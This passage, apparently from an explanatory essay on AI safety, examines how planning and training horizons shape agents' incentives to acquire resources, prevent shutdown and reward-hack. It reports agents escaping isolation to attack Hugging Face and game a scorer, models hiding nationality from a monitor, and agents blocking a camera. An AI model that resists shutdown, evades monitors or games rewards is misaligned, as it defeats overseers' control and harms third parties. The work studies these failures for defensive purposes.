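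A short horizon also does less to stop an agent from finishing an acquisition than from starting one. Suppose someone else, perhaps an employee who left an administrator account half configured, has already completed two of the five steps. The H = 8 agent then completes the other three, because doing so yields 2 × (8 − 3) = 10 units within its horizon, compared with 8 if it doesn't.

This arithmetic is the same whatever the agent is acquiring. The five steps could go into writing a test script that the company would want, or into obtaining a password that the agent has no permission to use. If both take five steps and double the agent's speed, both become worthwhile at the same horizon, and no choice of H allows one and blocks the other. A developer can separate them by horizon only if their thresholds differ. For example, if the script took two steps, it would be worthwhile above H = 4,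 and an agent with H = 8 would write it and not obtain the password. That separation would depend on luck, though, because in another task the password might take fewer steps than the script.

A penalty for using the password can separate them where the horizon can't. An agent that counts H steps gains H − 10 units by investing, so the penalty must be larger than that to deter it. The penalty has to exceed 2 units at H = 12 and 40 units at H = 50. This is an advantage of short horizons, since designers who underestimate the stakes are less likely to set the penalty too low. However, the penalty has to arrive within the horizon. If people would discover the password theft only in the second week, an agent that looks 12 commands ahead ignores the punishment.

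### A shutdown at a known time

Now suppose the agent earns 1 unit on every step, people will switch it off d steps from now, and it can prevent this at any point beforehand at a cost of 3 units. If it leaves the shutdown alone, it counts d units, or H if the shutdown lies beyond its horizon. If it prevents the shutdown, it counts H − 3. Prevention is therefore worthwhile when

H − d > 3.

With H = 8, this is true once d falls below 5. If the shutdown is due after step 100, the agent has no reason to interfere until it has completed 96 steps. With H = 20, the incentive appears 16 steps before the shutdown, and with H = 50, 46 steps before. A shorter horizon therefore delays the interference but doesn't prevent it.

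The agent doesn't have to act as soon as the incentive appears, because it loses nothing by preventing the shutdown one step later. But it can't put off the decision past the last step before the shutdown, when it compares 5 units with 1.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) distinguishes an incentive to avoid human override from mere "regret", which is what remains when no available way of avoiding it is worthwhile. The H = 8 agent moves from regret to incentive as the shutdown approaches. Seven steps before the shutdown, the agent would lose one of the eight steps it counts, but preventing the shutdown would use up three. Four steps before it, the agent would lose four steps, and prevention would still use up three.

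The horizon also determines whether an agent has any preference about being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent a shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will reliably cause a shutdown if it prefers the outcome with one. The H = 8 agent has neither preference while the shutdown is at least eight steps away, because it counts the same reward either way. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't mind interfering as such. If interfering took away none of the agent's reward, the agent would first have an incentive to interfere seven steps before the shutdown instead of four.

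A short horizon removes the incentive altogether in two situations. One is when prevention requires giving up too much. Even on the last step, an agent with H = 8 can lose only seven counted steps, so it never gives up 7 units or more to save them.

The other case is when prevention has to start early. An agent may be able to cancel a scheduled task on a server with one command at any time up to the last minute, but may have to ask the company's support desk long in advance to move the date. If the agent must act at least L steps before the shutdown and the total cost is C, prevention can be worthwhile only when H is greater than C + L. For a cost of 3 and a lead time of ten steps, H must be at least 14. Turner describes a small world in which the agent can avoid shutdown only by acting within the first two steps. If the shutdown came ten steps after the last chance to act, an agent with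 H = 8 would let the chance pass and would have a reason to interfere only after it could no longer do so.

Tests of such an agent have to allow for this delay. A trial that stopped at step 90 would show no resistance from the H = 8 agent, even if its instructions clearly stated that the shutdown was coming. The agent would interfere within the next ten steps.

### A moving horizon and a fixed end date

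The H = 8 agent starts to resist shutdown because its horizon moves. Lee distinguishes this receding horizon, which always ends H steps from now, from a shrinking horizon, which ends at a fixed deadline and so gets one step shorter with each step. The table shows how many steps of reward three agents would lose if they were shut down after step 100. Preventing the shutdown reduces an agent's reward by 3 units, so it is worthwhile wherever the number is above 3.

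| Steps completed | Moving horizon of 8 | Fixed end at step 100 | Fixed end at step 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 94 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 96 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 99 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

With a fixed end date, whether an agent has a reason to interfere with a shutdown doesn't change during the task. If the shutdown is at step 100, an agent that counts rewards only up to that step never has a reason to interfere, while one that counts them up to step 108 has a reason from the start. An agent with a moving horizon has no reason to interfere for most of the task, but gains one at the end, once its horizon extends past step 100.

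The comparison changes when people might switch the agent off at any time. With a 1% risk per step, as in Saklakov's model, an agent with a deadline 100 steps away starts with an expected loss of 37 steps' worth of reward, and the loss shrinks as the deadline approaches. If disabling the switch means giving up only one step of reward, the agent no longer has a reason to do it once fewer than 15 steps remain. An agent with a moving horizon of 20 steps always has another 20 steps to protect, so its expected loss stays at 1.8 steps' worth of reward for as long as it runs.

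A moving horizon can also cause mistakes near the end of a job. Suppose an agent with H = 12 first gets the chance to invest with eight steps left, and its scoring formula ignores when the job ends. The agent calculates that it will earn 14 units if it invests and 12 if it doesn't, so it invests. It then earns 6 units before the job ends, when it could have earned 8 by not investing.

The obvious remedy is to count only steps that are within H and no later than the planned end of the job. An agent with this combined limit gains nothing by running after its task ends, so it has no reason to prevent a shutdown scheduled for then. But people often don't know the end date. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that how long they are willing to run a system often depends on how well it performs. The limit also doesn't solve the problem for early shutdowns, which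 are the most important ones. If people decide to stop an agent with H = 8 after step 80 of a 100-step job, it again acquires an incentive to interfere four steps beforehand.

### Why successive plans can disagree

When an agent replans, its new plan often differs from the old one, usually for a good reason. Lee notes that the state, the target or the constraints may have changed. Language models also sample their plans at random, so a second call from the same position could easily return a different plan. In Maher's experiment with the spring, the first plan the model offered had on average 8.2 times the cost of the best possible plan, while the best of 15 had 1.3 times the cost.

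With a moving horizon, an agent's successive plans can conflict even when it learns nothing new and plans perfectly. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme example. At any step, an agent can stop and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 if it stops at once, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent with H = 2 counts only rewards from the current step and the next, so its best plan is to wait now and collect on the next step. On the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again, so it never collects the reward.

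An agent with a discount factor avoids this. With a factor of 0.9, for example, its best plan is to wait two steps and collect 3/4, and that plan remains the best as the agent carries it out. Lattimore and Hutter prove a general condition for such consistency, which is that the weights the agent gives to future dates must stay in the same proportions to one another as time passes.

A fixed end date meets this condition because, whenever the agent plans, every step before that date has a weight of 1 and every later step has a weight of 0. A moving horizon fails it because the weights change as the agent moves forward. On step 1, an agent with H = 8 gives full weight to step 8 and none to step 9, but on step 2 it weighs them equally. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, an earlier result by the economist Strotz shows that only a constant discount factor is consistent.

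*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory (2015)* treats inconsistency as bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think the inconsistency rarely does serious harm there, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

Frequent replanning has lowered performance in robotics, however. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained a controller to push a T-shaped block to a target in simulation, with plans of five short segments of movement. It succeeded in 88% of 50 trials when it carried out each plan in full, but in only 52% when it replanned after every segment. Training had scored only how close the block was to the target at the end of the plan, so the controller planned to take all five segments even when one was enough.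 Each replan reset that deadline, a problem Bansal and colleagues call "horizon-reset procrastination". Allowing four times as many actions didn't help, because the controller settled at a distance from the target. When they retrained it to arrive as soon as the target was reachable, success with frequent replanning rose to 94%.

Because the agent facing shutdown is inconsistent, even an honest plan can be a poor guide to what it does later. An overseer who reads the H = 8 agent's plan after step 90 finds eight steps of ordinary work and no interference. The plan hides nothing, because the agent has no reason to interfere at that point, but six steps later it does. Overseers who rely on reading plans would therefore have to check each new plan before the scaffold carries it out.

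Overseers can use the same inconsistency. Suppose they offer the agent, with eight steps left, a lock that would make the shutdown impossible to prevent. If the agent expects to follow its current plan, it loses nothing by accepting, because it doesn't intend to interfere. If it can predict that it will change its mind, it should even be willing to give up some reward for the lock. Within its eight-step view, it gets 8 units if it leaves the shutdown alone and 5 if it later uses 3 to prevent it, so the lock is worth up to 3 units. Lattimore and Hutter argue more generally that an agent that knows it is inconsistent may gain by giving up reward to restrict its later choices. Overseers have to offer the lock early, because four steps before the shutdown the same agent would give up reward to avoid it.

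## How long-range aims persist in agents that plan only a few steps

The agent with H = 8 has no reason to spend five steps acquiring resources, because its score stops at step 8 and it starts each round knowing only its current state. Few language-model agents are this limited. Consequences beyond step 8 can still affect an agent's actions through plans that run to the end of the task, estimates of how good a position is, notes from earlier rounds, habits, and other agents. Shortening the planning horizon may change very little if even one of these routes remains open.

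### Plans that run to the end of the task

Language models usually plan the rest of the task each time they replan, so an agent can replan every few steps without being short-sighted. In Wang and colleagues' robot experiments, every prompt contained the full task description with all its constraints, however soon the robot would replan.

In the 100-step investment example, an agent like this compares 100 units from working with 190 from investing, so it invests. If it overlooks the option at first, it can still invest when it replans, because investing remains the better choice until only ten steps are left. Suppose each new plan has an independent 2% chance of including the investment. An agent that replans after every step has 90 opportunities and an 84% chance of considering it at least once, compared with 2% for an agent that plans only once. Real chances wouldn't be independent, since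 a model tends to overlook the same things each time, but frequent replanning can still make a far-sighted agent more likely to find a way to gain power.

Asking for shorter plans doesn't prevent this, because the model can still choose the next few commands with the second week in mind. The designer would have to give the model a smaller goal, such as copying the next table, or score each option with a formula that counts only the results of those eight commands.

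A person or another program must plan the whole job to supply the agent's smaller goals. The agent's early actions may also block later ones. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, an object in the wrong place could obstruct a later one, so the robot sometimes had to place things in a particular order. A planner that considered only the next two placements could easily fill the space it needed for the third.

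### Terminal values and the idea of a good position

Even a planner that stops at step H can account for what happens afterward through its terminal value, the value it assigns to the state at step H. With H = 8, investing scores 6 and working scores 8 before terminal value is added. If the planner values having the resources at step 8 at more than 2 units, it will invest.

An accurate estimate would be much higher. After eight steps, 92 remain. An agent with the resources can earn 2 × 92 = 184 units in that time. An agent without them could spend five steps acquiring them and earn 2 × (92 − 5) = 174. Having the resources is therefore worth 10 units, five times what is needed to reverse the choice.

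| First eight steps | Reward within the plan | Accurate terminal value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 174 | 182 |
| Invest | 6 | 184 | 190 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead also chooses acquisition, because the first step of acquisition scores 0 + 190 = 190, while working scores 1 + 188 = 189. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) state the general result that, with an exact terminal value, a planner with any horizon of one step or more makes the same choices as one with unlimited foresight. This holds if both planners use the same discount factor and no constraints apply beyond the horizon. They conclude that the terminal value matters more to the design than the length of the horizon.

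Nobody can calculate the exact terminal value for a truck in traffic, so Hamze and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. In simulation, their three-step planner had no collisions and a lower cost than any of the alternatives, including one with no terminal value. Learning the estimate is the usual approach in engineering, according to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

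A terminal value can also remove the delay before an agent resists shutdown. Suppose preventing the shutdown lowers the H = 8 agent's reward by 3 units. If its terminal value is more than 3 units higher with the shutdown cancelled than with the shutdown still to come, the agent has a reason to interfere on the first step instead of only near the end.

A language model can supply this kind of estimate without numbers. If the scaffold prompts it to choose which of three commands would leave the migration in the best position, its answer may reflect everything it has learned about how migrations go. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes the judgement explicit by training a second model to score each possible step by the agent's chance of eventually finishing the task, and by how much the step improves that chance. The paper gives the example of an agent whose task is to post a comment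 on a web page. Going to the login page takes the agent away from that page, but it has to log in before it can post, so a good scorer should give the detour credit.

On a simulated shopping site, a small model reached 76.0 when its search used these scores, compared with 57.0 when the search used a model trained only to judge whole attempts. But obtaining an administrator's password can improve the chance of success, just as logging in does. Training a scorer only on whether tasks succeeded doesn't teach it to lower the agent's score for taking a password without permission.

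The simplest way to close this route is to set the terminal value to zero, but that makes the planner worse at anything that requires preparation. In *TACTIC* (2026), a robot controller succeeded at a maze task in 6 of 10 trials with a learned terminal value and 2 of 10 without it, although with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. A designer could instead give credit only for approved kinds of progress, such as tables that the agent has moved and checked. The agent would then keep some foresight but get no credit for acquiring accounts, or for useful preparation that the designer forgot to list.

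Even if the scaffold sets the terminal value to zero, the model may still contain its own estimate of later value. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares a model after reinforcement learning with a reference model and uses the difference to score each step an agent takes. These scores predict whether the agent will succeed, without a separately trained scorer. So even when a formula that looks only a few steps ahead ranks the options, the model proposing them may already favour steps that tend to lead to later success.

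### Plans, notes and summaries

Long jobs often involve more text than a model can read at once. Chen and colleagues distinguish agents that work on a job within one context, agents whose scaffold keeps the job going beyond that context, and agents whose memory persists across tasks and sessions. The last two kinds can pursue one long-range aim over a series of short sessions.

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, gave an agent ten days to reproduce a published reinforcement-learning result, with a person checking in once a day. A clock woke the agent 211 times. It reproduced the result even though its context was cleared or compressed 47 times. At the start of each session, it read a checkpoint file, the decisions its supervisor had already made, the plan, a list of open questions and the records of current experiments. The scaffold wouldn't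 let it end a session until it had updated the checkpoint.

The notes also changed what the agent did. A helper agent once stopped watching a job before it finished, which left a machine idle. The main agent added a rule against this to the instructions for every later helper. When the problem happened again, the rule became a check in the scaffold, and the problem didn't recur. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. This was a single campaign, but it shows that an agent can pursue one aim for days even when no session lasts that long.

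Reading about a half-finished acquisition in its notes can change a short-sighted agent's choice, because the agent may have reason to complete the acquisition even if it would never have started one. Notes can also contain instructions. Suppose Monday's plan includes "get administrator access before the difficult tables". If the agent on Thursday treats each completed item as progress, getting access scores well immediately. It doesn't need to know why the access would be useful, because the agent that wrote the plan has already looked ahead. Developers often include the previous plan in the prompt deliberately, a practice called a warm start, which Wang and colleagues use by default.

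Training can make an agent's notes better at preserving long-range aims. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), Zhu, Liang and colleagues let an agent record its plan and the facts it has verified, then clear everything else and continue from those notes. During reinforcement learning, the reward for the final answer also goes to all the earlier sessions. The agent therefore learns to write notes that help it after a reset, so its training horizon covers the whole task even though each session starts almost from scratch.

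To close this route, the scaffold could start every round with no record of earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues' results give some idea of what agents would lose. When they gave their note-keeping tools to Claude Sonnet 4, without further training, its accuracy on questions that need web research rose from 60.2% to 65.0%. The tools also let agents use a sixth to a seventh as much input text as a ReAct agent that keeps its whole history. Without notes, an agent could hardly complete a fourteen-day database migration unless it could work out from the servers what it had already done.

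Deleting notes can make an agent less safe, too. Nijkamp and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic summaries silently dropped constraints. An agent that remembers it needs access to a server, but not that its supervisor refused the request, is worse than one that remembers both. In Nijkamp and colleagues' system, the same files preserved the plan and the limits on what the agent could do.

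A compromise would be to keep facts and restrictions but discard plans. The agent would lose Monday's instruction to get access but keep the fact that an account is half configured. The designer would also have to control where else the agent can write, because it could use a file on the server as a note even if the scaffold doesn't treat it as one.

### Habits that need no foresight

An agent can do something that helps only later without looking ahead. Engineers usually back up a database before they move it, and the guides they write tell others to do the same. A language model trained on those guides may start a migration with a backup, even though the backup helps only if something goes wrong in the second week. A formula that scored only the next ten commands would count the time spent on the backup but not its later benefit.

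The same guides may recommend setting up an administrator account on the first day. Reinforcement learning on earlier tasks can also instil such habits, if acquiring access early often led to success. In either case, the foresight came from the guides' writers or from training, and the model doesn't need any when it acts. An overseer who reads its reasoning might find no long-range aim there, only a remark that migrations normally begin this way.

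How much a habit matters depends on how the agent chooses its actions. In a ReAct loop, habits affect behaviour directly. In a planner like Maher's, where a formula chooses among the model's proposals, a habit can lead the model to propose the investment, but a formula that counts only eight steps still rejects it. When a model both proposes the options and judges them, habits can affect both.

A designer could therefore let a formula make the choice, but few office jobs have a formula that measures success well. The designer could also restrict permissions. A habit of creating accounts has no effect on a system that won't let the agent create them, but the agent then has to wait for a person whenever it needs an account. Retraining can weaken the habit itself, but useful and dangerous habits can be closely related. Training that discourages a model from preparing for trouble might also discourage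 it from making backups.

### Other agents that take up unfinished work

Several agents together can acquire something that would take any one of them too long. Suppose five agents, each with H = 8, can do the five acquisition steps in parallel, one step each, and all of them can use the resources afterwards. The acquisition now takes one step instead of five, which lowers the threshold from 10 steps to 2. Each agent still plans only 8 steps ahead, but it now compares 2 × (8 − 1) = 14 units from joining in with 8 from working alone, so it joins in.

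Agents can also continue one another's work. An agent that counts rewards only until its own task ends has no reason to care what happens afterwards, but it may leave notes as part of its normal work. If another agent finds the notes and takes up the same aim, that aim outlasts the first agent.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident from July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

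Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

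The agents came to share aims as well as information. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. To help the others, some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. OpenAI also describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but ran it after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part.

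Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scoring program, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. This looks much like an informal terminal value, since the agents treated access as worth having before they knew how they would use it.

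Notes and habits may both have helped the agents' aims persist. OpenAI's technical report describes agents in training that wrote notes to shared systems, often as a form of memory, and other agents then discovered these notes. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board by July 6, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents recreated it two days later by a completely different method. The old messages were gone, so something else must explain the new board. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, making the idea more likely to occur to the agents. They may also have worked it out again. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent behind the main board didn't know that others had already started exchanging messages elsewhere.

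The incident is much weaker evidence about planning horizons. Nobody varied or measured how far ahead the agents planned. Some of them had large enough budgets to run for days, and neither investigation describes any limit on their foresight. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the board, but a longer run gives an agent more time to find the board, however far ahead it plans.

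The agents may not always have needed long plans. Wijk and colleagues describe their attempts to evade automated security checks as "fairly myopic", because the agents dealt with whatever was blocking their next move. If so, short-sighted steps contributed to an attack that lasted for days. But the investigators caution that they could have missed more sophisticated attempts, and they didn't study how training had produced the behaviour. The incident shows that aims can spread between agents and outlast the runs in which they began, but not that this would have happened with agents that had short planning horizons.

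Stopping individual agents didn't close this route. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time on July 12, and activity on the board fell sharply. But a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted its method for signing messages. To close the route, a designer would have to remove the places where agents can leave messages for one another and train agents not to treat messages from strangers as instructions.

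OpenAI is now doing both, and says that the wider response has taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. There are also continuing drawbacks, because the agents needed the shared system to install software, and OpenAI trains its models to work together so that they finish large jobs faster. Measures that take less work may also help. In preliminary experiments, the scaffold and standing instructions from OpenAI's products made models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test.

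### What a designer would have to limit

| Route | What to limit |
|---|---|
| Plans that run to the end of the task | The goal the model receives, or the steps that count when the agent chooses |
| Terminal values | Credit for the position at the end of a plan, including the model's own judgement of it |
| Plans, notes and summaries | What passes between rounds and sessions, including files the agent leaves elsewhere |
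| Habits | What earlier training rewarded, or which actions the agent can take |
| Other agents | Places where agents can leave messages, and whose instructions they follow |

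## Limiting the horizon in training

Training shapes an agent's underlying model before a designer restricts the agent's plans, notes and permissions. Reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards, so it can teach a model to prepare for the future even if no written plan mentions the preparation. The training horizon may therefore matter more than anything in the scaffold.

### How reinforcement learning teaches preparation

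Suppose developers train the agent from the investment example on many practice runs of the 100-step task. In most early runs it works at every step and earns 100 units. In a few runs it happens to spend the first five steps acquiring resources, and these runs earn 190. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)r_T,

where r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the first step of acquisition gets credit for 190 units and a first step of ordinary work gets credit for 100. Training makes the acquisition more likely each time this happens, until the agent starts nearly every run with it.

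The model can act on the resulting habit without foresight, so the habit can survive in a scaffold with a short planning horizon. If the scaffold is set up to request eight-step plans, the first five steps may well be spent acquiring resources.

Myopic training credits each action only with the current step's reward, r_i. A step of acquisition then gets 0 and a step of work gets 1, so training discourages acquisition however often the agent tries it. If training instead credits an action with the rewards of K steps, including the current one, the agent learns to start acquiring only when K is greater than 10. The threshold is the same for a planner that counts H steps.

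A limit on the planning horizon is harder to undo when it is trained into the model than when it is set by the scaffold. A customer who finds an eight-step lookahead too restrictive can put the same model in another scaffold, but this doesn't remove a habit learned in training, which is stored in the model's weights.

Purely myopic training has an obvious drawback, though. It would also discourage useful preparation, such as backing up the database.

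### Adding an overseer's forecast

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is an attempt to keep the short training horizon and still teach useful preparation. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, credit an action a in state s with

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person, a model of human preferences or an AI system that follows written principles. Because training can take place offline, the forecast could even come from a prediction market or a whole research project. But it must come from judging the action, and not from watching what the action led to.

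Approval plays much the same role in training as a terminal value does in planning. If the overseer's forecast is accurate, the agent learns to invest, just as a one-step planner with an exact terminal value chooses to. If the overseer sees no use in the acquisition, the forecast is the same for both actions, and the agent learns to work. An agent trained with MONA therefore learns to prepare only in ways that the overseer understands and values before seeing the results.

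Farquhar and colleagues use an example from the board game Go to explain why this might be worth having. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. In Go, the reward is exactly what people want, so a winning strategy is good even if nobody understands it. On most real tasks, the reward only approximates what people want. A high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery, or it may be reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. Because people may be unable to tell which it is, MONA forgoes such discoveries in order to avoid reward hacking.

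Limiting the horizon in training targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. It does nothing about a single action that wrongly gets a high reward, such as a flattering answer.

### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show how MONA changes an agent's incentives. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The agent has a control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward that training credits to that action.

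In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the run. Each of these states affects a reward the agent is trained to maximize, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the agent is trained to maximize only the immediate reward and the approval, which both depend on the state the action directly produces. Later states affect neither, so the agent has no control incentive over them or over later rewards, including later approval.

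The agent still has a control incentive over the present approval, so it can gain by making an action look more useful than it is. Step size also matters. An overseer can probably judge a step of the database job if it is a single command. But a 300-line script could create an account, use it and delete the evidence, all within one rewarded step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate, and they concede that this could severely restrict a very capable agent.

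The theorem describes what training rewards and doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. An agent could take the first step of a hack because that step looked good for some other reason, and then find the second step rewarding by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think long hacks are much harder to find by accident than by deliberate optimisation, which seems plausible, but they don't prove it. A longer horizon also doesn't always lead to more reward. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent that optimises one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead ends with −91.

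### Three experiments and a failed fourth

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods within each setting. Ordinary training credited earlier steps with later rewards, and MONA did not.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a Python problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward, but its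 code did better on the held-back tests. It gained nothing from making its tests easy, because the code's score didn't count towards the step in which it wrote them. The results were similar across ten training runs with each method.

The starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction affected what the model tried during training.

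In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality, even an indirect one. The researchers made up the applications so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A model that could convey nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it would therefore score better.

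With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced the model's score, so its decisions depended on the hidden information. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing nationalities made no difference to its score.

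The researchers once accidentally ran this experiment with the monitor's reward reversed, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still hid it. The researchers suspect that the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality openly, and that this steered the training towards a hidden code. A model's existing tendencies can evidently affect what it learns as much as the reward does.

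The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver one box. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can score twice. Blocking the camera takes time and earns nothing immediately, like the first steps of an investment. An agent with a long enough training horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. The approval came from calculating how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position.

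A fourth experiment did not produce the problem MONA was supposed to solve. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this, and one signalled that it was willing to pay a lot by opening with a bid of 0.0001. But they always drifted back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training set-up, which was more complicated than in the other settings. A long training horizon rewards such strategies, but an agent still has to find them and keep using them.

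### Intermediate horizons

A developer can set the training horizon between one step and the whole run. Training can count actual rewards for the next M steps and use the overseer's forecast for everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues tested the training horizon directly by varying it in the camera grid.

As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With perfect forecasts, it did the job properly even at the shortest horizon. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, agents with short horizons tended to fail at the task altogether and needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

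That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what hacking looked like in this grid and could count how often it happened. A developer who didn't know what to look for would have trouble finding the safe range, because measured reward goes up when hacking begins. The grid was also tiny, and the researchers calculated the agents' policies exactly instead of training a language model. They chose the grid because longer sequences were impractical with language models.

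### Approval that depends on results

The easiest way to forecast how useful an action will be is to try it. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial in which they gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the score of its decision as the approval. The summary-writing model was still trained myopically, but it soon learned to encode nationality in the summaries' tone again, because the fixed copy responded to it.

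This happens because the approval now depends on a decision made after the summary. In the causal diagram, a path therefore runs from the summary through that decision to a reward that counts in training. The training horizon is still nominally short, but the reward for the earlier step now depends on the later result.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The most cautious overseer approves a command only if it would help the overseer do the job alone. This blocks any strategy the overseer couldn't carry out. An overseer could instead predict how useful the command will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments on language models.

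Giving the forecast to a better forecaster lets through more strategies, both good and bad. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly expect a high score and bid accordingly, without telling anyone why. Simulating the rest of the job lets through still more of both. In the extreme case, the overseer lets the agent finish the real job and bases approval on the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

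This ranking counts against methods that developers like because they are cheap. For example, Xi and colleagues trained a step scorer for web agents based on whether attempts eventually succeeded. Using that scorer as the approval in MONA would let later results affect the reward again, including the results of unauthorised access.

### A reproduction, and what it adds

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzes data that the original researchers released from neural-network agents they had trained in the camera grid. The analysis confirms the contrast between ordinary and MONA training. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, it hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Because these figures come from the original training runs, the analysis is a check on the published result but not independent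 evidence for it.

In the original grid, approval came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could do. Heath instead trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In Heath's best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

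Without longer training runs, this result is only weak evidence that preventing hacking makes agents worse at their job. These agents trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned the job, or it might have learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

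It is also uncertain how much performance MONA loses with a good overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the value of handing over to an expert after the current action, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. So MONA can exceed human performance, but it will get less measured reward than ordinary training when both work perfectly. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still expect to notice and correct reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also warn that training against a weak monitor leaves in place the behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

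### From reward hacking to power-seeking

These experiments measured reward hacking. None gave an agent the chance to gather general-purpose resources, copy its weights or avoid being switched off. Easy tests help a model with one coding problem, and an encoded summary helps it with one loan. Neither is much use for any other goal, so neither counts as power-seeking.

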